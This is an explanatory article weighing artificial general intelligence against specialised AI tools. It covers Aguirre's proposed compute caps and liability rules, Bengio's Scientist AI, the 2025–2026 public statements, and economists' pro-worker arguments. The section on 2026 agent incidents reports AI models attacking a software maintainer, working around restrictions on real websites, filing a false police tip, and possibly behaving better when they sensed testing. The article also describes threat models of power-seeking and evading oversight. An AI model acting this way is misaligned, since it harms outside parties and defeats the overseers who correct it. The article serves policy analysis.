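# Whether artificial general intelligence is desirable compared with specialised AI tools

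## What is being compared when AGI is set against specialised tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set out to build it. Some researchers, economists, companies and campaigners argue that societies should build AI tools for particular purposes, such as predicting the shape of a protein or driving a car, and stop short of AGI. Others hold that general systems offer benefits no set of tools can match, or that a tools-only policy could not last. Much of the disagreement is factual, about what specialised tools can do, who would gain from general ones, and whether any limit on AGI would hold. Some of it arises because people sometimes mean different things by "AGI" or "tool".

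### Kinds of AI system

A specialised AI tool, such as a chess program or image-recognition software, does one task or works in one domain. Many writers call this narrow or domain-specific AI. Developers must retrain such a tool before it can do anything else. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) adds that the tool's scope is predictable. A chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will not start doing something other than chess.

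General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, whatever its level of skill. Its scope is harder to predict than a specialised tool's. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, but the model also acquired abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. The EU's AI Act, as worded on *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a training run of more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is low, so a model can legally count as general-purpose while being far from AGI. Aguirre puts the leading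 models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, a hundred to a thousand times the threshold.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), sets a higher bar, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, does not qualify as superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain.

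### Rival definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition excludes abilities that nobody pays for, and it doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform or how much work counts as "most". Aguirre mentions a cruder commercial definition. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft equated AGI with AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue.

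Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of three properties: high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI, in his usage, has all three at or above the level of the best humans. He concedes that no single person meets this standard, though a large group of top experts could meet it together. OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy, breadth across most paid work and better-than-human performance.

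Other definitions leave autonomy out. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists developed for people. GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues require roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. A system that only answers questions could in principle be AGI under either of these definitions, but not under OpenAI's or Aguirre's.

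The same system can therefore count as AGI or not, depending on who is judging. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of today's models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that the parties largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, suggested some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, pointing to Claude's ability to write code at the level of the company's top engineers. Yet *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still places today's AI in the narrow category, which it defines as a system with a single function. That label fits badly with models that write code, translate and prove theorems.

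Whether someone favours AGI can depend on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. The same person could welcome a system with the abilities of a median adult and oppose one that beats the best experts at everything.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's three properties also work as a way of sorting systems, apart from his argument that their combination is dangerous. He gives a test for each:

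- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions with real consequences, without much human oversight. It is also strong if someone could easily adapt the system to do so.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, in the case of a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

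| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak: it returns a prediction and takes no action | Weak | Strong |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how it compares with expert drivers |
| Chatbot of the GPT-4 generation | Weak | Strong | Below expert level |
| AI agent of late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong in programming and mathematics, uneven elsewhere |

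An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal by taking many actions on its own. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026, among other things, AI systems rewrote Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks. The systems also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. They also constructed a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

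An agent of this kind is strong on all three dimensions by Aguirre's tests, and under his proposals its developer would need a national authority's approval before training it. It is still not his full AGI, which must perform essentially every cognitive task at the level of top experts. Genewein and colleagues use a much lower bar, the median human, but they also judge current models superhuman in many respects and not yet general enough. The systems of late 2026 are therefore strong on all three dimensions without being AGI, and most of the practical argument is about systems like these.

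A table with "strong" and "weak" in it hides differences of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 3 on both when it has tools such as control of a web browser. By these scores, the step from chatbot to early agent raised autonomy but not generality. Their generality scale counts how many kinds of task a system has mastered. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, uses the minimum level of performance a system reaches across tasks. A system with many mediocre skills does well on breadth but badly on minimum performance.

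Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score how much a system can change in the world around it, which Aguirre treats as part of autonomy. They give the example of two versions of a medical AI, one that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review and another that administers treatment directly through connected devices. The two could have the same medical knowledge but carry very different risks.

### Three ways of being specialised

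The word "specialised" covers three different situations. In the first, developers train a system on only one domain. AlphaFold, the standard example, has no underlying general ability that anyone could unlock. According to Aguirre, it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

Much commercial AI software is a general model sold as a specialised product. The vendor adds instructions, data and an interface for lawyers or accountants, but the model could do much more than the product offers.

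Law or contract can also confine a system to one use. A licence might allow a general model to be used only for billing, or a regulator might approve it for a single purpose. These limits restrict what users may do, and they hold only as far as someone enforces them.

Systems can also combine general and specialised ability. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" class between narrow and general, for systems with expert skill in several domains. Aguirre imagines developers dividing a fixed amount of computation equally between general training and training for very high ability in a narrower range.

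Suppose a hospital buys software that uses a general model to summarise patient records and suggest diagnoses. The vendor has instructed the model to decline non-clinical requests, and the contract forbids other uses. To a doctor using it, this is a specialised tool, but the underlying model is still general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, whose definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The model would also fail Aguirre's test for narrow AI, which requires that developers specifically designed and trained the system for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.

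The assistant might do better on his test for passive AI, as long as it only drafts and suggests. But he also asks whether a system would stay passive after modest changes, and an engineer could perhaps connect the assistant to the hospital's drug-ordering system with little work.

Burnell and colleagues instead recommend assessing the whole system, with its built-in tools, because results for the bare model would not represent how the system performs in use. That is the sensible test for the hospital, which needs to know how the product behaves in its current form. A regulator worried about what the product could become has reason to assess the bare model as well, and the two sets of results can differ and both be correct.

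A rule against general-purpose models would therefore ban the assistant, but a rule against AGI would not necessarily do so. Aguirre would keep the assistant, or something close to it. He recommends "tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human direction because its makers limit its autonomy, its generality or its intelligence. Such AI can still be quite general. He pictures AGI in a hospital as one system that would analyse all incoming patient data, read every new medical paper, design treatments, manage clinical trials and schedule the staff. It would match or beat the top specialist in each field, and it could run several hospitals at once. For most buyers, the relevant comparison is between that system and the assistant, as AlphaFold represents only the most specialised end of the range.

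### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a machine takes over a task from a person, while augmentation means that it helps a person do the task better. If the hospital assistant drafts a discharge letter and the doctor corrects and signs it, the software augments the doctor. The same software automates the task if the letter goes out without the doctor reading it.

Aguirre argues that AGI could replace workers one for one, while lesser systems can augment them or displace some of them. But specialised tools can also automate whole jobs, as a driverless car does when it replaces the driver. Aguirre quotes Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, describing the appeal of "vertical" agents, which serve a single industry, as the chance "to automate the work entirely". General chatbots, by contrast, have mostly assisted people who keep their tasks. Preferring specialised tools is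 therefore different from preferring augmentation, though the same people often prefer both.

### What "desirable" leaves open

In December 2026 the leading public models are general and increasingly work as agents, so whether to have general-purpose AI at all is no longer a practical question. The remaining decisions are how much further to push its abilities, which systems to deploy, and how much autonomy to give them in each setting. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI systems doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years, so the time for these decisions may be short.

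Any comparison with AGI needs to state the alternative, because there are several. AGI can be compared with keeping today's models and going no further, with steadily better specialised tools, with AGI at a later date under better safeguards, or with AGI in the hands of a rival. Even a society that froze AI's abilities in 2026 would still face a great deal of cheap automation, because running the same models would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

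The comparison also depends on who benefits. In its charter, OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit "all of humanity", but a gain for humanity as a whole can include heavy losses for some people. When a company replaces its staff with AI, it saves the wages they lose, and customers may or may not see lower prices. People who accept the same forecast can disagree about whether the outcome is desirable because they give different weight to those who lose.

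People's interests also differ depending on when they live. Aguirre accepts that his policy would delay some cures and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks the delay is justified because AGI could still come later, once its makers can guarantee its safety. A patient who will die within five years has reason to weigh that delay differently from someone born in 2060, for whom it matters more that the change goes well than that it comes soon.

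The opposing camps say similar things about who should judge. Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide, deliberately, whether to build more powerful and independent systems. OpenAI writes that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, not only the companies that build the most capable systems. But Aguirre wants the public decision before anyone builds AGI, whereas OpenAI's charter commits the company to attempting to build it directly.

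## The case for controllable tools instead of AGI

Aguirre argues that societies should decide against AGI, at least for now. In his view, the gravest dangers of AI come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and most of what people want from AI does not need all three. He therefore wants societies to build systems that lack at least one of them. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, though he wrote *Keep the Future Human* in his own name.

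### Why the combination is dangerous

Systems that are strong in only one of autonomy, generality or intelligence are familiar and mostly manageable. An auction bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo plays Go better than any person. *Keep the Future Human*, in its chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, counts all of these among the least problematic systems. Combining these properties removes the usual checks. An intelligent system can find plans its users would never have thought of, and a general one can draw those plans from any field, including those in which nobody has tested it. If it is also autonomous, it can carry out a plan before anyone has looked at it.

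Aguirre describes two ways people could lose control of such a system. In one, the system takes control. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system told to make money or reduce pollution has a reason to seek them, whatever else its designers wanted. Aguirre compares this to corporations, which end up seeking political influence to protect their profits. He argues that developers can train a model to act as if it cares about people but have no method for making it care, and that a capable system could tell when it was being watched.

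In the other, people hand over control. Suppose a company's rivals use AGI advisers that make faster and better decisions. A chief executive who insists on understanding each decision falls behind, so her job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead" on an AGI's advice. Aguirre also imagines a chief executive whose staff all work at a hundred times her speed. During her eight-hour day, each of them would do 800 hours of work, or about twenty ordinary working weeks. Nobody disobeys her, but she no longer directs the company in any useful sense.

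Some dangers of AGI would remain even if it obeyed its owner perfectly. A government that believed a rival was about to obtain a controllable AGI that would give it a decisive advantage would have reason to steal or sabotage the system, or to attack the rival. Aguirre also expects AGI to concentrate power and displace workers through permitted, profitable use, which safety training does not prevent.

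He concedes that an autonomous general system at the level of a human expert might be manageable, because the world already more or less manages many clever people who act on their own. But he worries that development would not stop at that level, since companies would keep competing and AGI could help to design its successor. Part of the danger he attributes to AGI is therefore the danger of superintelligence, and someone who thinks that development could pause between the two has less reason to oppose AGI itself.

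### The agent incidents of 2026

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, his evidence of AI systems misbehaving came mainly from evaluations. In 2026, some misbehaved on real systems. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This resembles the gap Aguirre describes between knowing what people value and acting on it.

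Anthropic's own *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

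The incidents partly support Aguirre's premise, since both autonomy and generality mattered. A chatbot with the same knowledge could have written the malicious code, but a person would have had to submit it. An agent that could do only one kind of task would not have moved from an evaluation to a murder inquiry.

The incidents are weaker evidence that high intelligence is also necessary. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and it did not need expert ability to send a false tip. The July test also ran under unusual conditions, with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. But they also said more often that they were being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. None of the incidents included a comparison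 with narrow agents.

The incidents also involved no loss of control in Aguirre's larger sense. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limited what the agents could do without making them less general or intelligent. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview about the incidents, Kaplan rejects predictions of catastrophe but accepts that AI carries real risks. The incidents do support the narrower claim that developers cannot yet reliably keep a general agent to its assignment.

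### Why most benefits might not need AGI

Aguirre thinks that if societies stopped short of AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use existing models, and some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. The world already has physicists and medical researchers, and it needs better tools for them more than it needs AI to replace them. For work that requires both breadth and skill, Keep the Future Human proposes combining AI and ordinary software components that pass work to each other in ways people can follow. The combined system would be general and highly capable, though no single component would be close to AGI.

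Aguirre allows that AGI might have some enormous benefit that no tool can provide. He would still wait, because a society that builds AGI badly may not get a second chance. The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that waiting lowers the probability of an irreversible disaster from *p* to *q*, that *V* is the value of everything a good outcome would bring, and that *C* is the value of the benefits lost during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

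(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

Since *V* includes the whole human future, even a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. But the argument fails if waiting does not make AGI safer, either because safety research stalls or because a less careful developer builds AGI in the meantime. The risk after waiting, *q*, is then as high as the risk now, *p*, and the delay brings only losses.

### Leaving out one property

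Developers can build a strong system that lacks one of three properties: generality, skill or autonomy. A driverless car is autonomous and skilled but narrow. A personal assistant could be autonomous and general but not skilled enough to do much damage. A question-answering system could be general and skilled but passive, so that a person has to act on its answers.

The passive option offers the most because it keeps both breadth and expertise, but it is also the hardest to secure. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could do this most simply by asking the system what to do next, having ordinary software carry out the answer, and repeating. Aguirre suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or that avoid questions about what to do.

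Aguirre also wants guarantees of the kind that engineers give for aircraft and other critical equipment. Each guarantee would state the probability of a failure and give a reason to believe that figure. The most ambitious version would use mathematical proof to show, for instance, that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025, researchers could prove simple properties of short programs. Proving them for a large neural network is much harder, and he expects AI that writes proofs to help.

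### The four measures

Aguirre proposes four measures to keep development away from the combination. The first is accounting for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Developers would report every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or running at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. The count would include the computation used to generate any AI-made training data. The total for a small model that learned from a large one would therefore include the large model's total, so a company couldn't hide a huge training run behind a small product.

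Governments would then cap compute at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ a second for running. The training cap is ten to a hundred times what the leading models of early 2025 used. The running cap is far above the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second that, by Aguirre's estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs to handle text as fast as a person. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, would have needed about 10²⁰ to keep pace with people on a set of abstract puzzles. At early-2025 efficiency, the running cap would therefore have allowed that kind of reasoning at human speed but not at a hundred times human speed.

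Chips could help enforce the caps, for instance by running only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms would erode any fixed limit. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a task that required ten times the cap would fit under it after about two and a half years.

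Because a cap would have to be very low to prevent AGI by itself, Aguirre also proposes strict liability. Under ordinary fault-based rules, an injured person has to show that the developer did something wrong. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even without fault, as the law already requires for explosives and wild animals. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Safe harbours would return a developer to the ordinary rules if it could show that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or safe. Aguirre likes this measure partly because legislators could pass it before anyone had written detailed technical standards.

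The last measure is tiered regulation, which uses the three properties directly. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
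| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap |

This scheme's only outright ban is on exceeding the caps, which Aguirre intends as a barrier to superintelligence. Although the essay's subtitle refers to closing the gates to AGI, an AGI under the caps would be legal if its developer could prove it controllable. Aguirre says nobody yet knows how to do that.

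Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* (May 2026) develops the programme. Its launch text, reproduced on a supporter's blog (Donline, 2026), describes an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that would give companies a market incentive to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. The framework singles out autonomy, whereas the 2025 liability rule required all three properties. Oversight would increase with a system's capability and risk, and limits on compute would block superintelligence but allow other development.

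The series also covers more than AGI. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the series, Aguirre discusses races for attention, attachment and automation as well as superintelligence. By this account, a companion chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it would be a problem even though it is far from AGI. Aguirre now also asks for "purpose-built" tools, which suggests tools more specialised than the fairly general assistants he accepted in 2025.

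### Specialised systems can also do great harm

One objection is that some of the worst things AI could do would not require generality or autonomy. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with software that designs drug molecules. The software normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic, but the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

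Aguirre's measures would barely affect a system like AlphaFold. It is narrow and passive, so it qualifies for a safe harbour on two grounds, and its developer would face no requirements before training. It also falls below the compute limits, since by Aguirre's figures it took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, a fifty-thousandth of the reporting threshold and a five-millionth of the cap.

Aguirre anticipates part of the problem. He says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. In the chapter on tools, he also calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, because anyone who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. His general reply is that tools are neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Someone still has to choose a molecule,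 obtain the ingredients and make the weapon, and governments can watch for those steps. Regulators also know what a virology model is for, whereas a general model may contain the same knowledge along with much else.

The reply works for the drug software, but it does not show that narrowness is enough to make a tool safe. An autonomous weapon is also narrow, and it kills when it works as intended. A pathogen designed with a specialised tool could be as deadly as many of the disasters Aguirre expects from AGI. The combination is different because it could cause a disaster that nobody intended and nobody could then stop. A policy of building tools would therefore need separate rules for dangerous subjects such as virology, and those rules would have to cover small models too.

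### Testing a system against its purpose

Another argument for tools, which does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, is that they can be tested for safety. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres point out that engineers normally begin by specifying what a system is for and the conditions in which it will work. They can then test whether it does the job safely in those conditions. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can say which tests would be sufficient. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build well-scoped systems instead of AGI.

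In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) extend the point to research. They describe a "generality debt", in which developers who count on a system's future flexibility can put off deciding what it should do, for whom, and how to tell whether it works. Since researchers do not agree on what AGI is, they also cannot agree on whether a result brings it closer. The paper recommends setting specific and more varied goals, and involving a wider range of people in choosing them.

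A tool with a clear purpose can still fail. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of software from Epic, a supplier of hospital records systems, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

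The tool's specialised purpose did not prevent this failure, but it made it easy to recognise. Anyone with the hospital's records could compare the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. There is no equivalent comparison for a system meant to be generally helpful.

Defenders of general systems can reply that a hospital should test a general model for each use, as it would a specialised tool. This is a good reply if the model only summarises patient records. In that case, the testing argument is a reason not to approve a general system for every use at once, but a much weaker reason not to build one. The reply is weaker for autonomous agents, because an agent chooses its own intermediate steps and can end up in situations that no tester planned for. For example, a test plan for Claude Haiku 4.5 probably would not have included a police website for unsolved murders.

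Gebru and Torres's argument is also broader than Aguirre's, because it applies to today's general chatbots as well as to future systems that are autonomous and highly intelligent. Aguirre would keep many of these chatbots, whereas a strict reader of Gebru and Torres would want developers to say what each one is for.

### Drexler, Bengio and Suleyman

Other researchers have proposed powerful AI without AGI in Aguirre's sense, and they differ in what they would limit. The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services. Each does a bounded task with a limited budget and time, then delivers its result. One might design a part, another might check the design, and others would develop new services as people asked for them. The collection could eventually do any task, so the general ability would belong to it rather than to a single agent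 with its own goals.

Aguirre recommends a modular approach that he credits Drexler with developing, but the two differ over speed. Drexler was largely predicting how AI would develop, and he thought automating AI research could bring very fast progress without any system becoming a unified agent. Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and he wants caps to prevent a runaway. Drexler's predictions have also proved partly wrong. Developers found it cheaper to train one general model and adapt it to many jobs than to train a separate system for each, although the adapted products often look to users like the services he described.

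Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, would remove autonomy and keep the other two properties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his proposed "Scientist AI", which would have no goals and take no actions. One part would build explanations of the world from data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use these explanations to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use the system to generate and compare hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action will cause serious harm. Software would block the action if that probability was too high.

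In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in funding, to develop the idea. It planned to demonstrate the method starting with openly available models, hoping that governments, donors or companies would then pay for a version at the scale of the leading systems. Scale matters because, as Bengio has said, a guardrail has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. A Scientist AI able to supervise the strongest agents might therefore exceed Aguirre's caps. It would also be the kind of passive system that Aguirre worries someone could turn into an agent, so its safety would depend on who had access to it and what they connected it to.

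Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, which develops the company's own models, proposed a version of this idea in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). He wants very advanced systems that concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and stay within limits under human control. He rejects unbounded, highly autonomous systems. A system that diagnoses better than any doctor but does nothing else would be a specialised tool with superhuman skill, like AlphaFold, rather than a superintelligence in the usual sense.

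Microsoft's products only partly fit this description. MAI-Transcribe-1, which the company released in April 2026, transcribes speech and is a specialised tool. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft announced a month earlier and built with Anthropic's technology, is an agent that carries out long office tasks using a customer's email, calendar and files. Approval steps and permissions restrict it, but people buy it because it is general and can work without constant direction.

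The medical work that Suleyman uses as an example is also less specialised than it sounds. Microsoft's diagnostic system gets its ability from general models such as o3. In 2025 it solved about 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors working without their usual references solved 20%.

### What the two public statements ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement supports AI tools and proposes no limit on AGI itself. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry.

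*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March and is much broader. It repeats the demand about superintelligence, with the same two conditions, and adds that:

- people must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly;
- developers must not design AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction;
- highly autonomous systems need independent review before development if it isn't obvious that people can control them;
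- developers and deployers must be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, with criminal penalties for executives in some cases.

Other clauses protect children, privacy and family life, and require AI that does the work of a doctor or lawyer to meet the same legal duties. The declaration praises "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" but never mentions AGI. A company could build AGI and comply with much of the text if the system were controllable and passed review. It is less clear that the company could comply with all of it, because the preamble rejects a race to replace people in most jobs and another clause requires democratic support for major changes in work.

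The page names four of its 908 individual signatories: Bengio, Suleyman, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Its signatories also include 313 organisations. Hardin's (2026) press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. This breadth shows that people who agree on little else can agree on keeping humans in charge. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on a compute cap, which the declaration does not propose.

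Suleyman's signature is the most awkward, because Microsoft has a team with "superintelligence" in its name. He can hold both positions if humanist superintelligence stays within particular domains, but that depends largely on whether Microsoft keeps to that limit.

In a supplementary statement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, supports the spirit of the principles but objects to the assumption that AI adoption is inevitable. The institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and asks for workers to have a say in research and development and in how employers use the results.

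## The economists' case for AI that raises the value of human skill

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could make workers' skills more valuable, but that companies put too much effort into replacing workers. All three are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Acemoglu and Johnson were among the winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. Unlike Aguirre's main argument, theirs does not depend on anyone losing control of AI.

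The economists call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is the know-how that a particular task requires. It earns a good wage only if it is needed for valuable work and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but in the US the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

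### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they change the tasks people do. The labour share, in the last column, is the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
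| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating: gives workers' tasks to machines | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require other people's expertise | A clip-on sensor that reads blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for the people who did the task before | May rise or fall |
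| New-task-creating: produces tasks that require new expertise | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to plan and install | Rises | Rises |

All five usually raise output per hour, but that does not guarantee higher pay, because prices may fall. Suppose an electrician wires ten rooms a week at $150 each, and a better tool lets her wire twenty. If competition pushes the price down to $90 a room, her weekly earnings rise from $1,500 to $1,800. If the price falls to $60, her earnings drop to $1,200, and augmentation has left her worse off.

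Automating a task reduces demand for people to do it and can also make their training worthless. Workers often accept the first effect but resist the second. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened to do the storytelling that studios pay them for. Acemoglu and colleagues do not oppose automation, since it lowers prices and can raise wages elsewhere, but the harm is concentrated among people whose expertise loses its value.

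The blood oxygen sensor shows why levelling expertise has mixed effects. Measuring blood oxygen used to require one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician can now read the number from a screen. The technician becomes more valuable, while the others lose some work unless they can move to harder cases.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider only technology that creates new tasks to be unambiguously pro-worker, because it creates demand for expertise without making anyone else's expertise less scarce. They estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. The job title "data scientist", for example, dates from 2008, and by 2024 the US had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. New jobs are not always good ones, though. Amazon created many warehouse jobs,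 but they paid little because people could learn them quickly.

New tasks may go to people other than the workers displaced by automation. After 1980, much of the new work in the US was professional, technical or managerial, and it often required more education than the displaced clerks and factory workers had. "Unambiguously pro-worker" therefore describes the effect on workers as a group, and particular workers can still lose. Most technologies also combine several of the five kinds.

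### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate how design could affect pay by imagining three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The US had 161,000 such mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The job requires specific vocational training, and mechanics without federal certification must work under supervision.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person exactly what to do. Its developers eventually want robots to do the physical work too. Mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them, because airlines no longer need to pay for scarce expertise. Some people still gain, since the job opens up to workers who would otherwise have earned less. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect when they let people work as drivers without knowing a city's streets. Many more people became drivers, but their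 average earnings fell from 67% of the US average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

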